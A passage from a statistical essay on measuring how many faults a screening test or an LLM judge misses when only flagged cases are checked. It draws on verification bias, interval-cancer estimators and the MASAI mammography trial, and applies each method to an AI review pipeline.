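| **1** | 25 | 94% | 74%–99.8% |
| **2** | 50 | 89% | 69%–99% |
| **4** | 100 | 80% | 61%–94% |
| **8** | 200 | 67% | 51%–82% |

These intervals come from the binomial distribution, which, unlike the bootstrap, allows for misses that the sample happened not to include. Four times as many reviews would roughly halve the interval's width. With 16 faults in 1,460 reviews, the interval would run from about 71% to 87%.

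A team can get a somewhat more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by using the judge's scores to choose which answers to read. If it reads 156 answers from the low-scoring group and 209 from the lowest-scoring group, and weights them accordingly, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 49 to about 39. The gain is modest because the 7,625 lowest-scoring answers contain only 25 misses, and a sample of 209 will often include none of them.

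Checking also requires more expert review as the judge improves. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 misses, the experts must read about 270 passed answers. If the judge missed only ten faults, they would have to read about 2,400. Wang finds the same pattern for calibration. With an error rate of ε, no method can detect calibration errors as large as ε until there are roughly 1/ε labelled items, enough to expect about one error in the sample. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, that is about 100 labels, and measuring the size of the calibration error takes many more. The result doesn't transfer directly to sensitivity, but both measurements depend on seeing errors, which are rarer when the model is good.

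### When reviewers act on signs nobody recorded

The missing-at-random assumption fails when the decision to verify a case depends on something unrecorded that is related to the truth. A doctor may send a patient with a negative scan for angiography because the patient looks grey and sweaty, but not record those signs. Including more patients would make the resulting estimate more precise but no less biased.

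Alonzo describes Zhou's 1993 extension of the correction, which expresses this influence as two ratios. For flagged items, λ1 is the probability that reviewers examine a faulty item divided by the probability that they examine a sound one. λ0 is the same ratio for passed items. When both equal 1, Zhou's method gives the same answer as Begg and Greenes's. Otherwise, the odds of a fault among reviewed items in each group are λ times the true odds, and dividing by λ corrects them.

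In the earlier case, experts reviewed 365 passed answers that users had complained about and found 20 faults. If nobody logged the complaints, the ordinary correction estimates 500 misses and a sensitivity of 44%. But the experts saw 20 of the 100 real misses (20%) and only 345 of the 9,025 sound answers (3.8%), so λ0, the ratio of these two rates, is about 5.2. Dividing the observed odds of a fault, 20/345, by 5.2 gives a fault rate of 1.1% among passed answers, which returns the estimate to 100 misses.

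The method works only if λ0 is known, and it can't be estimated from the reviewed items. Calculating it here required the true number of misses, which is what the team was trying to find. Alonzo also mentions a Bayesian version that replaces each fixed ratio with a range of plausible values and carries that uncertainty into the result.

An analyst can work out every result that the data allow instead of choosing values for the ratios. Kosinski and Barnhart do this in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003) and call the set of results the test ignorance region, where "ignorance" refers to the missing diagnoses. They write that any adjustment for unrecorded influences rests on "ultimately uncheckable assumptions". Their model for the heart-scan data, mentioned earlier, makes such assumptions, but the region does not.

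For the stress-echocardiography study, 30 patients with a positive test and 379 with a negative one had no definitive diagnosis. Let a be the number of the 30 who were ill, and b the number of the 379. Adding them to the verified patients gives:

**Sensitivity = (43 + a) / (58 + a + b)**

**Specificity = (392 − b) / (429 − a − b)**

Sensitivity is lowest when a is 0 and b is 379, at 43/437, or 9.8%. It is highest when a is 30 and b is 0, at 73/88, or 83.0%. Specificity is also lowest in the first case, at 26.0%, and highest in the second, at 98.2%.

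The region is more informative than the two separate ranges because it excludes some pairs of values that the ranges allow. The verified patients alone gave a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 65.0%. Each is possible on its own, but a sensitivity of 74.1% would require a specificity of at least 91%, so they cannot both be true. Alonzo makes the same point with a plot of the region, which contains the Begg–Greenes estimate but not the uncorrected one.

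A range from 9.8% to 83.0% is valid but not very useful, and most of the region is implausible. Few cardiologists would believe that all 379 unverified patients with a negative test had heart disease. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses a single number, Γ, to limit how far unverified cases can differ from verified ones. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the odds of a positive outcome for unverified cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for verified ones. With Γ = 1, the data are missing at random. Mansouri uses the limit to bound a model's average loss on its worst cases, but it also works for sensitivity. For the echocardiography data, it gives the following ranges.

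| Γ | Possible sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% |
| 2 | 19.0%–31.5% |
| 5 | 15.0%–45.6% |
| 10 | 13.0%–57.2% |
| No limit | 9.8%–83.0% |

The table shows the assumption each conclusion requires. For the test to catch more than half of the cases, the odds of disease among unverified patients would have to differ from those among verified patients by a factor of more than five. That is possible if doctors chose which patients with negative tests to send for angiography by how ill they looked. These ranges account only for missing diagnoses. Chance adds further uncertainty, since only 28 patients with a negative test had angiography.

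The value of Γ has to come from outside the data. Alonzo notes that, with additional tests or patient characteristics, an analyst can fit a model of verification and test statistically whether true disease status influenced it. But the result depends on the model's other assumptions, which cannot be confirmed without the missing diagnoses of the unverified cases.

### Selective labels and trained models

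The third failure can also damage a model trained on reviewed items. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a stent or bypass operation. The training patients had all had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries. Among catheterised patients, the models' area under the ROC curve was between 0.740 and 0.770.

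Schubert and colleagues then applied the models to emergency patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no diagnosis, so the researchers used serious heart problems or death within 30 days as a substitute. The area fell to between 0.381 and 0.478. An area below 0.5 means the models tended to give higher scores to patients who did better.

The proposed explanation is that doctors usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG is therefore a sign of a kind of heart disease that ECGs often do not show, while among everyone else it is reassuring. A model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal result as a sign of disease, and applies this to people for whom it is reassuring.

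Models trained to recognise types of heart attack that usually show on an ECG still worked on untested patients, with areas under the curve of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an area of 0.310, which is worse than chance. Heart problems and deaths are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, since some have other causes and some missed disease leads to neither. But the same reversal appeared in a simulation where every patient's true status was known. Weighting by the true probability of selection, which depended on information the model never saw, prevented the reversal, but weighting by the recorded input did not.

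A pipeline team could repeat this mistake by training a judge on expert verdicts from its own queue. If experts see a clean-looking answer only after a user complains, most of the clean-looking answers in the training data may be faulty. The judge would then learn to rate clean-looking answers as likely to be faulty.

Some conclusions hold whatever the hidden labels are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an algorithm already in use could be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair. They fill in every missing outcome with the current algorithm's own decision, which is the most favourable case for that algorithm because it is then right about all of them. If an alternative still does better, it would do so whatever the hidden outcomes were. If outcomes are missing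 at random and every kind of case has some chance of a label, they can calculate the exact trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing between classifiers. It calculates the largest and smallest differences in error that the unread labels could produce. Sometimes the labels already read are enough to settle the choice, even though each classifier's error rate is still uncertain.

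If the existing labels are not enough, a team can choose which to collect next. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some outcomes and then recovering about 16% of them. Recovery removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity when his method chose the outcomes, and 16% when they were chosen at random. This comparison understates the value of random sampling, because the calculation applies the same limit Γ to the remaining hidden cases regardless of the recovered outcomes. A random sample also lets the team estimate what the remaining cases are like, without any assumption about Γ.

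### Random checks at known rates

If a computer draws the sample from all passed items, reviewers' private impressions cannot influence the selection. λ0 then equals 1 by design, and the exact intervals above are valid.

The correction depends on reviewers finishing the sample. Suppose they find four faults but skip 15 of the 365 answers because they are long or confusing. If all 15 are sound, the estimate is 100 misses and a sensitivity of 80%. If all 15 are faulty, the sample contains 19 faults, so the estimate rises to 475 misses and sensitivity falls to 46%. Skipping 4% of the sample has left a range of 34 percentage points in the sensitivity estimate, before accounting for sampling error. It is better to draw a smaller sample and finish it.

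Medical researchers cannot always use this design because, as Cronin and Vickers point out, it exposes people with no sign of disease to discomfort, expense and possible complications.

Random checks of AI systems can also run continuously. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) send every decision below a confidence cut-off to an expert and spot-check the rest at a fixed rate, γ. They aim to keep the share of all AI errors that escape review close to a target, α, so with a target of 10%, review should catch about 90% of the errors.

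The cut-off moves as experts find errors. With α = 10% and γ = 5%, an error found below the cut-off lowers it by 0.1 of a step, since the rule already catches errors there. An error found in a spot check raises it by 17 steps, because it represents about 20 errors above the cut-off, 19 of which nobody saw. The method doesn't require accurate confidence scores, and poor scores only mean that experts must review more decisions.

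The expected share of errors that escape is guaranteed to be within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of the target, where η is the step size and n is the expected number of errors. For the earlier judge, which made 670 errors in 10,000 verdicts, η = 0.01 and γ = 5% give a margin of 120/670, or 18 percentage points. With ten times as many verdicts, the margin would be 1.8 points. For a judge that made only 50 errors in 10,000 verdicts, it would be more than 100 points, so the guarantee would be useless.

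Gibbs and colleagues offer a second version for rare errors, which limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. Its margin in the example is 120/10,000, or 1.2 percentage points, however few errors there are. But it doesn't limit the share of errors that escape, so a judge that makes 50 errors in 10,000 verdicts would meet a limit of 0.5% even if experts caught none of them.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the approach on AI responses to unsafe requests. They took confidence scores from GPT-5.4 and used human ratings to determine which responses were unsafe. On a set of 7,040 responses, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target. On a smaller set of 1,361, it was slightly above the target for two of the three methods they tried. Their guarantees assume the expert is always right, so errors the expert also misses are not counted.

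## Interval cancers: counting the misses that surface later

Doctors can seldom biopsy a random sample of people whose screening test was clear, so cancer screening programmes wait for missed cancers to appear. A tumour that a screen missed usually keeps growing, and if it causes symptoms, the patient sees a doctor. An interval cancer is a cancer found after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one.

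### Following everyone who screened negative

The patient may go to any hospital, so the screening unit often never hears of the diagnosis. Programmes therefore link their records to a cancer registry, which collects every cancer diagnosis in a region from several sources. Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, used such links for 7.3 million mammograms taken in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between April 1997 and March 2003. They found 21,281 invasive cancers diagnosed within three years of a clear mammogram, or 2.91 per 1,000 women screened.

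An interval cancer that never reaches the screening records counts as a correct negative, so incomplete records make a programme look better. Regional interval cancer rates ranged from 2.28 to 3.79 per 1,000, and Bennett and colleagues think some of the low rates reflect missing cases, because some regions did not routinely exchange data with their registry in the early years. Rates also dipped about 33 to 35 months after the screen. Bennett and colleagues suggest this happened because some units invited women back early and some women with symptoms waited for their next screening appointment instead of seeing a doctor.

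Researchers can use insurance claims where registry links are hard to arrange. *German mammography screening program* used claims from North Rhine-Westphalia to estimate a programme sensitivity between 71.0% and 76.4% for 2010 to 2016, similar to an earlier estimate from registry data.

### Two estimators of sensitivity

The detection method treats interval cancers as the misses and cancers found at screening as the catches:

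**Sensitivity = screen-detected cancers / (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers)**

The proportional incidence method ignores the screen-detected cancers. It compares the rate of interval cancers with the rate at which cancers would have appeared if nobody had been screened:

**Sensitivity = 1 − (interval cancer rate / expected rate without screening)**

The two can give different answers for the same test. Fred Hutch's *Digging into the math ‘behind the screens’ of cancer surveillance* (2023) describes an invented blood test for ovarian cancer. Of 1,000 people who take it, 50 have the disease. The test finds 25 of them, and 15 others develop symptoms within the two years before the next screen. The detection method leaves out the ten cancers that are still undetected, so it gives 25/40, or 62.5%, although the test found only half of the 50.

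Suppose that 30 of the 50 cancers would have caused symptoms within two years without the test, and that the test finds half of these and half of the 20 slower ones. Then 15 cancers surface within two years instead of 30, and the incidence method gives a sensitivity of 1 − 15/30, or 50%, which is correct.

The statistician Nicholas Day argued in 1985 that the detection method is logically unsound. It counts slow tumours as catches even if they would not have surfaced before the next screen, but it counts a tumour as a miss only if it does surface in that time. Suppose the same 1,000 people also have 40 slow tumours that would not cause symptoms within two years, and the test finds half of them. The detection method now gives 45/60, or 75%. The test is no better, and the incidence method still gives 50%.

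Overdiagnosis means finding a slow tumour that would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. A test that leads to more overdiagnosis scores higher under the detection method. *Sensitivity and specificity of lung cancer screening using chest low-dose computed tomography* lists length bias as another problem with the method. Slow tumours stay detectable for longer, so a screen finds more of them.

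### What happens when new tumours appear

An interval cancer may also come from a tumour that did not exist, or was too small for any test to find, on the day of the screen. Both estimators count it as a miss. In a simple model of the combined effect, tumours arise at a constant rate and remain detectable but symptomless for a period called the sojourn time, which is exponentially distributed with a mean of m years. Everyone has a first screen with true sensitivity S and the next screen T years later.

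If one cancer per year would surface without screening, there are m hidden tumours on the day of the screen and the test finds S·m of them. A share 1 − e^(−T/m) of those would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen. The number of interval cancers is therefore T − S·m·(1 − e^(−T/m)), and the two estimators become:

**Detection estimate = S·m / (T + S·m·e^(−T/m))**

**Incidence estimate = S·(m/T)·(1 − e^(−T/m))**

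With a mean sojourn time of four years, they give the following results.

| Years until the next screen | Detection, true value 80% | Incidence, true value 80% | Detection, true value 50% | Incidence, true value 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 91.6% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 35.2% |

With almost no follow-up, the detection method gives 100% for any test that finds at least one cancer, as does reviewing only flagged items. With longer follow-up, new tumours lower the estimate, which can be close to the truth by accident, as it is for the better test at two years. The incidence estimate is too low whenever new tumours surface, and the error grows with the interval. The incidence estimate is better interpreted as the share of cancers due to surface before the next screen that the programme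 caught early.

Lange, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Test sensitivity in a prospective cancer screening program*, used a model to analyse the detection method. They call the method's result "empirical sensitivity" to distinguish it from true sensitivity. American researchers had reported an empirical sensitivity of 0.87 for digital mammography, which corresponds to a true sensitivity of 0.82 if the mean sojourn time is 3.6 years. More recent estimates of the sojourn time are longer and imply a lower true sensitivity, as low as 0.58 according to Fred Hutch. Etzioni, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Measures in Studies of Cancer Early Detection Biomarkers*, note that the bias also depends on how often a positive test leads to a confirmatory examination and how accurate that examination is.

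### Both estimators on the same data

Castiglione, Visioli and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District*, calculated both figures for a stool test that detects hidden blood. People aged 50 to 70 took 27,503 tests between 2000 and 2002, and screening found 65 bowel cancers. The Tuscany Cancer Registry recorded 16 more within two years of a negative test. The registry's rates for people of the same age and sex implied about 61 cancers without screening.

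The detection method gives 65/81, or about 80%. The incidence method gives 1 − 16/61, or 73.8%, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 85.0%. Part of the gap comes from unfinished follow-up. People with a negative test contributed 44,815 years of observation, while two full years each would have given about 52,800. The incidence method allows for this because the expected number of cancers covers the same 44,815 years. The detection method makes no such adjustment, so its count of missed cancers omits those that surfaced after observation stopped.

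The sensitivity estimate fell with time since the negative test. In the first year, six cancers appeared where 35 were expected, giving a sensitivity of 82.9%. In the second year, ten appeared where 26 were expected, giving 61.5%. *Estimation of screening test (Hemoccult®) sensitivity in colorectal cancer mass screening* explains that the ratio of observed to expected cancers shortly after a negative test is roughly one minus the sensitivity, and that its later rise mainly reflects the sojourn time.

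In principle, an analyst can therefore extrapolate back to the day of the test. Under the model above, the ratio t years after the screen is 1 − S·e^(−t/m). If every screen is treated as a first one, the two Florence figures fit a true sensitivity of about 96% and a mean sojourn time of 3.3 years. But if two of the ten second-year cancers had surfaced in the first year, the fit would give 81% and about nine years. Sixteen cancers are too few to separate misses from new tumours this way.

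The detection method also gave the higher sensitivity in the Nottingham bowel-screening trial in England, which used an older stool test. *Interval cancers in a randomized controlled trial of screening for colorectal cancer* (1999) reports 59% by the detection method and 54% by the incidence method. The gap was widest among people who were 65 or older when they joined, and for cancers in the lower part of the colon. According to the paper, this suggests that tumours in those groups may grow more slowly. Day's objection predicts the largest gap for slow-growing tumours.

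### Misses by the test and misses by the programme

Screening programmes have several steps, so an interval cancer can also follow a positive test. In Florence, two people had a positive stool test and a follow-up examination that found no cancer, but were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Counting these cancers as misses lowered sensitivity from 73.8% for the test to 71.5% for the programme.

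According to *Outreach and Inreach Organized Service Screening Programs for Colorectal Cancer*, the sensitivity of the stool test in Taiwan's national programme rose from 66% in the first period to 75% in the second. But when the researchers also counted as misses the cancers in people who had a positive test and then either no follow-up or a follow-up that found nothing, sensitivity was 62% and then 61%. The improvement in the stool test had brought no measurable gain for the screening process as a whole.

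### The expected rate

The incidence method depends on the cancer rate that screened people would have had without screening, which nobody can observe. A randomised trial offers the best substitute, because its control group shows what happens without the test. *Test Sensitivity in the European Prostate Cancer Screening Trial* (Auvinen, Raitanen and colleagues, 2009) compared 39,389 men who had a negative PSA test with 79,525 men in the control group. Sensitivity after the first screen was 0.87 in Finland, 0.87 in Sweden and 0.93 in the Netherlands, though the Swedish estimate had a wide confidence interval, from 0.62 to 1.00. These figures cover only cancers that surfaced, not the many that biopsies have found in men with a low PSA.

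Routine programmes have no control group, so Castiglione and colleagues used rates for the general population. They warned that people who attend screening may have a different risk from those who don't. If the true expected number of cancers in Florence were 20% higher than 61, sensitivity would be 78% instead of 74%.

The background rate of cancer becomes harder to estimate as a screening programme ages. Andersen, Törnberg and colleagues (2014), in *A simple way to measure the burden of interval cancers*, point out that after some years there is no comparable unscreened group left, and the rate from before screening began is out of date because breast cancer has become more common. In Norway, the estimated background rate was 18 cancers per 10,000 women a year, and 18.3 interval cancers per 10,000 women surfaced in the two years after a first negative screen. The incidence method therefore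 gives a sensitivity of 49%, but it would give 59% if the true background rate were 22.5.

The British programme compares its interval cancers with an expected number that allows for some misses, based on an older Swedish trial. Background incidence had risen by an estimated 11% since that trial, so Bennett and colleagues raised the expected rates to match. In the second year after a screen, the observed rate was 1.13 per 1,000, against an expected 0.65 before the adjustment and 0.72 after it, so rising incidence explains only a small part of the excess.

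Andersen and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't use the expected rate. Their interval cancer ratio is the number of interval cancers divided by all cancers in screened women, whether or not screening found them. This equals one minus the detection method's sensitivity, so it has the weakness that Day described. They compared it with the proportional measure in 12 European mammography programmes. The table converts some of their figures into sensitivities.

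| Programme | First screens, detection | First screens, incidence | Later screens, detection | Later screens, incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copenhagen** | 87% | 66% | 75% | 60% |
| **Florence** | 87% | 70% | 66% | 53% |
| **Norway** | 78% | 49% | 73% | 49% |
| **Navarra, Spain** | 90% | 78% | 78% | 72% |

The detection figures are higher than the incidence figures in every case, by up to 29 percentage points. The gap is larger at first screens, which find slow-growing tumours that have accumulated over many years. In Norway the detection figure fell by five points between first and later screens, while the incidence figure did not change.

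The correlation between the two measures was 0.76 for first screens and 0.58 for later ones (the paper's abstract gives 0.81 and 0.65). That is strong enough to rank programmes roughly, but not to estimate their sensitivity. Andersen and colleagues accept that the ratio makes programmes with more overdiagnosis look better, but they consider the effect small because reliable estimates from Denmark and Florence put overdiagnosis at 1% to 5% of breast cancers.

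According to *Future Prospects of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, European guidelines for bowel screening recommend the detection method, even though it can overestimate sensitivity, because the cancer rate without screening is hard to obtain.

### The MASAI trial

The largest test of an AI system against interval cancers so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and followed them for two years. In the intervention group, the AI system scored each mammogram, decided whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

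Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it met that aim because the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. It did not show a reduction, since a ratio of 1 lies well inside the interval.

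Sensitivity, by contrast, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial calculated sensitivity with the detection method, and both sensitivities can be reproduced from its counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.37 per 1,000) | 262 (4.96 per 1,000) |
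| **Interval cancers** | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| **Sensitivity** | 338/420 = 80.5% | 262/355 = 73.8% |

About two thirds of the 6.7-point difference in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity would have been 78.4% if AI had only raised the number of cancers found, and 76.2% if it had only lowered the interval cancer rate.

Day's objection applies to this part. Allowing for the slightly different group sizes, AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers. If all of them would otherwise have surfaced within two years, there should have been about 75 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years after the screen, or never.

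In situ cancers are still confined to the milk ducts and rarely cause symptoms, so few of those that screening misses surface later as interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without, and that seven and four, respectively, surfaced later. Sensitivity for in situ cancer is therefore 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, although AI-supported screening found about 50% more of these cancers.

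The extra detections may still be valuable. Finding a cancer three years before it would cause symptoms may well help the patient, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms exposes the patient to unnecessary treatment. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively. The next round of screening should help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because cancers that AI found early will be missing from it. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study that round.

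Randomisation also allows a comparison that needs neither the expected rate nor the screen-detected cancers. Both groups have the same expected rate, so it cancels when one miss rate is divided by the other. AI-supported reading missed 0.88 times as many of the cancers due to surface as standard reading did. If the incidence method gave 60% for standard reading, it would give about 65% for AI-supported reading (range 53% to 74%). This result is weaker than the published sensitivities suggest, but the comparison does not count slow tumours as successes.

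### True misses and new tumours

Radiologists can recheck the earlier mammogram of a woman with an interval cancer to see whether the tumour was already visible. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, did this for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. They mixed the images with 90 normal ones, and three radiologists read them all without knowing where any cancer had appeared. If any of them saw something suspicious, the three discussed the case.

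The radiologists would have called the woman back in 37 of the 119 cases (31%), which Subelack and colleagues classify as potentially missed. In the other 82, they saw nothing that justified calling her back. They could not compare the earlier images with those from the time of diagnosis, so they could not confirm that the suspicious area was the cancer.

Screening records show the stage at which each of those 37 cancers may have been missed. In 14 cases, nobody referred the mammogram for joint discussion. In eight, the radiologists discussed it and cleared the woman. In the other 15, the programme called the woman back for further examination, sometimes including a biopsy, and still did not find the cancer. More than half of the potential misses therefore happened after the first reading had raised a concern, so better first readings would not have prevented them.

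Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers from Bergen, Norway, in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*. Screening there used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces thin slices through the breast. The reviewing radiologists knew where each cancer had appeared.

| Finding on the earlier image | Interval cancers |
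|---|---|
| **Obvious sign at the site of the cancer** | 8 (17%) |
| **Subtle sign that would not necessarily justify a recall** | 10 (22%) |
| **Non-specific sign, no reason for a recall** | 9 (20%) |
| **Nothing that justified a recall** | 19 (41%) |

Doctors diagnosed 17 of the 19 cancers in the last row more than a year after the screen, which fits with many being new or very small when the image was taken. But an image with no visible sign cannot show whether the tumour was absent or just invisible to X-rays. Both count as interval cancers, though only a tumour that was already present is a miss in the two-by-two table.

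The share of clear misses also depends on the review method. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which it ranged from 4% to 40% across methods. Radiologists who know where a cancer is may see signs they would have passed over in a normal session.

Programmes can also check negatives sooner. In cervical screening, a second reader may quickly recheck slides that the first reader considered normal, though *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* warns that no tissue examination confirms this second opinion. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, women with a negative mammogram but a high AI risk score had an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate in women without the scan.

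### Late-surfacing errors in an AI pipeline

Errors that an AI pipeline misses can also surface later, when users complain, an appeal reverses a decision, or code that passed review fails in use. In the running example, the judge flags 400 of 500 faulty answers, experts correct them, and the other 100 reach users. If users notice a quarter of those, 25 errors surface.

The detection method gives a sensitivity of 400/425, or 94.1%, when the true value is 80%. It leaves out the 75 misses that nobody noticed but counts 300 caught faults that users would not have noticed either. The incidence method compares the 25 misses that surfaced with the number of errors that would have surfaced without the judge, which is a quarter of 500, or 125. This gives 1 − 25/125, or 80%. The incidence method is accurate only under three conditions.

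Complete follow-up requires the team to connect each late error to the original answer and to the judge's verdict on it, as a registry link does for patients. If 10 of the 25 complaints go to a support system that nobody links to the review log, the team counts only 15 errors and estimates a sensitivity of 88%. An expert also has to confirm each complaint, because users sometimes complain about correct answers.

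Most breast tumours that keep growing eventually cause symptoms, much as a faulty program may crash, but a plausible false statement in a report may never draw a complaint. The estimate is also wrong when the judge and the users notice the same things. Suppose the judge catches 400 of 500 faults, and users would have noticed 40% of those it caught but notice only 10% of those it missed. Without the judge, 170 errors would have surfaced, and with it, ten do. The incidence method then puts the judge's sensitivity at 94.1% and the detection method at 97.6%, when it is actually 80%. Checking a random sample of passed answers avoids this problem.

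The background rate, taken from complaints before the team introduced the judge, goes out of date faster than cancer incidence does, because developers replace the AI system that writes the answers. Suppose a new version makes 250 faults in 10,000 answers instead of 500, and the judge catches only 60% of them. It still misses 100, and 25 of those lead to complaints. A team that still uses the old background rate of 125 complaints would go on reporting that the judge catches 80% of faults.

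The team can measure the background rate by sending a random share of answers to users without acting on the judge's flags, as a control group. A group of 1,000 answers would contain about 50 faults, of which 12 or 13 would surface. By chance, that count could easily fall anywhere from 6 to 20, which would put estimated sensitivity between 58% and 88%. A control group means knowingly letting faults through, which is acceptable for film recommendations but not for medical advice.

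An error found late is easier to classify in a pipeline than in cancer screening, where the tumour may have developed after the screen. A fault is normally in the answer from the start, so finding it later means the pipeline missed it. The exceptions are answers that become wrong later, such as a statement about current law, or code that stops working after another program changes.

A team that only wants to know which of two judges misses less does not need the background rate. It can assign answers to the judges at random and compare the numbers of late errors, as MASAI did with interval cancers. This works if users are equally likely to notice the faults each judge misses. The comparison needs many answers because late errors are rare. MASAI included nearly 106,000 women, and its results were still consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase.

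## Comparing two tests when only flagged items were checked

A team can find out which of two judges catches more faults, and by what proportion, if both judges read the same answers and experts review everything that either one flags. The team doesn't need to know how many faults both judges missed, so it doesn't have to wait for late errors to surface.

### The ratio of sensitivities

Suppose the team in the running example considers replacing its judge and runs the old and new judges on the same 10,000 answers.

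| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both judges flag** | 360 | 250 | 610 |
| **Only the old judge flags** | 40 | 225 | 265 |
| **Only the new judge flags** | 70 | 315 | 385 |
| **Neither judge flags** | 30 | 8,710 | 8,740 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Experts review the 1,260 answers in the first three rows. The old judge caught 400 faults and the new one 430. If F is the unknown total number of faults, dividing one sensitivity by the other removes it:

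**Relative sensitivity = (430/F) / (400/F) = 430/400 = 1.075**

The new judge catches 7.5% more faults than the old one. The unknown number of sound answers cancels in the same way, so its false positive rate is 565/475 = 1.19 times the old judge's. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, credit Schatzkin and colleagues (1987) with showing that these ratios can be estimated even when nobody verifies the negatives.

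The ratio does not determine either sensitivity. The true sensitivities here are 80% and 86%, but 40% and 43% would give the same ratio. The team knows only that the sensitivities are at most 85.1% and 91.5%, because the experts found 470 faults.

Only the 110 faults that one judge caught and the other missed help to rank the judges, since both caught the other 360. Those 110 split 70 to 40. If the judges were equally sensitive, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

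*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* likewise shows that when classifiers are compared by accuracy, an item they all label the same way cannot change their order. But such an item can decide the choice when each classifier keeps only its most confident verdicts. Suppose two judges give identical verdicts on two items, one right and one wrong, but each judge is more confident about a different item. If each keeps only its more confident verdict, the judge that keeps the right one wins. A team that escalates by confidence therefore cannot skip expert review of the items on which its judges agree.

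The new judge catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) expresses this trade-off as the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. Here it is 90/30, or three. This ratio depends on prevalence. If only 1% of answers were faulty, then with the same two judges, the new one would catch six more faults and raise about 94 more false alarms, or nearly 16 for each extra fault caught.

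### Estimating what both judges missed

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, apply it to screening in which only people with a positive result get a diagnosis. The simplest form of the method assumes that the two tests miss cases independently. The number of cases that both judges missed would then be 40 × 70/360, or about eight.

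The true number is 30, because the judges tend to miss the same faults. Their misses have a correlation of 0.23, close to the average of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured between the errors of ten language-model judges. Real judges may therefore share many more misses than this simple estimate suggests.

Adding more tests reduces the number of cases that all of them miss. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, a study that gave women three tests, reports most results as ordinary sensitivities because it assumes that almost none of the women negative on all three had disease. That assumption is more plausible for tests that detect different signs of disease, such as abnormal cells and a viral infection, than for several language models reading the same text. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

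### When one check chose the reviewed items

The ratio is fair because both judges influenced which answers the experts saw, but most archives of expert reviews come from a single judge's queue. The next table compares the true figures with those the team would calculate from each possible set of reviews. In the last two rows, the team counts every unreviewed answer as sound.

| Answers reviewed | Old judge's sensitivity | New judge's sensitivity | Old judge's precision | New judge's precision |
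|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 10,000** | 80.0% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 43.2% |
| **Flagged by either judge** | 85.1% | 91.5% | 45.7% | 43.2% |
| **Flagged by the old judge** | 100% | 90.0% | 45.7% | 36.2% |
| **Flagged by the new judge** | 83.7% | 100% | 41.1% | 43.2% |

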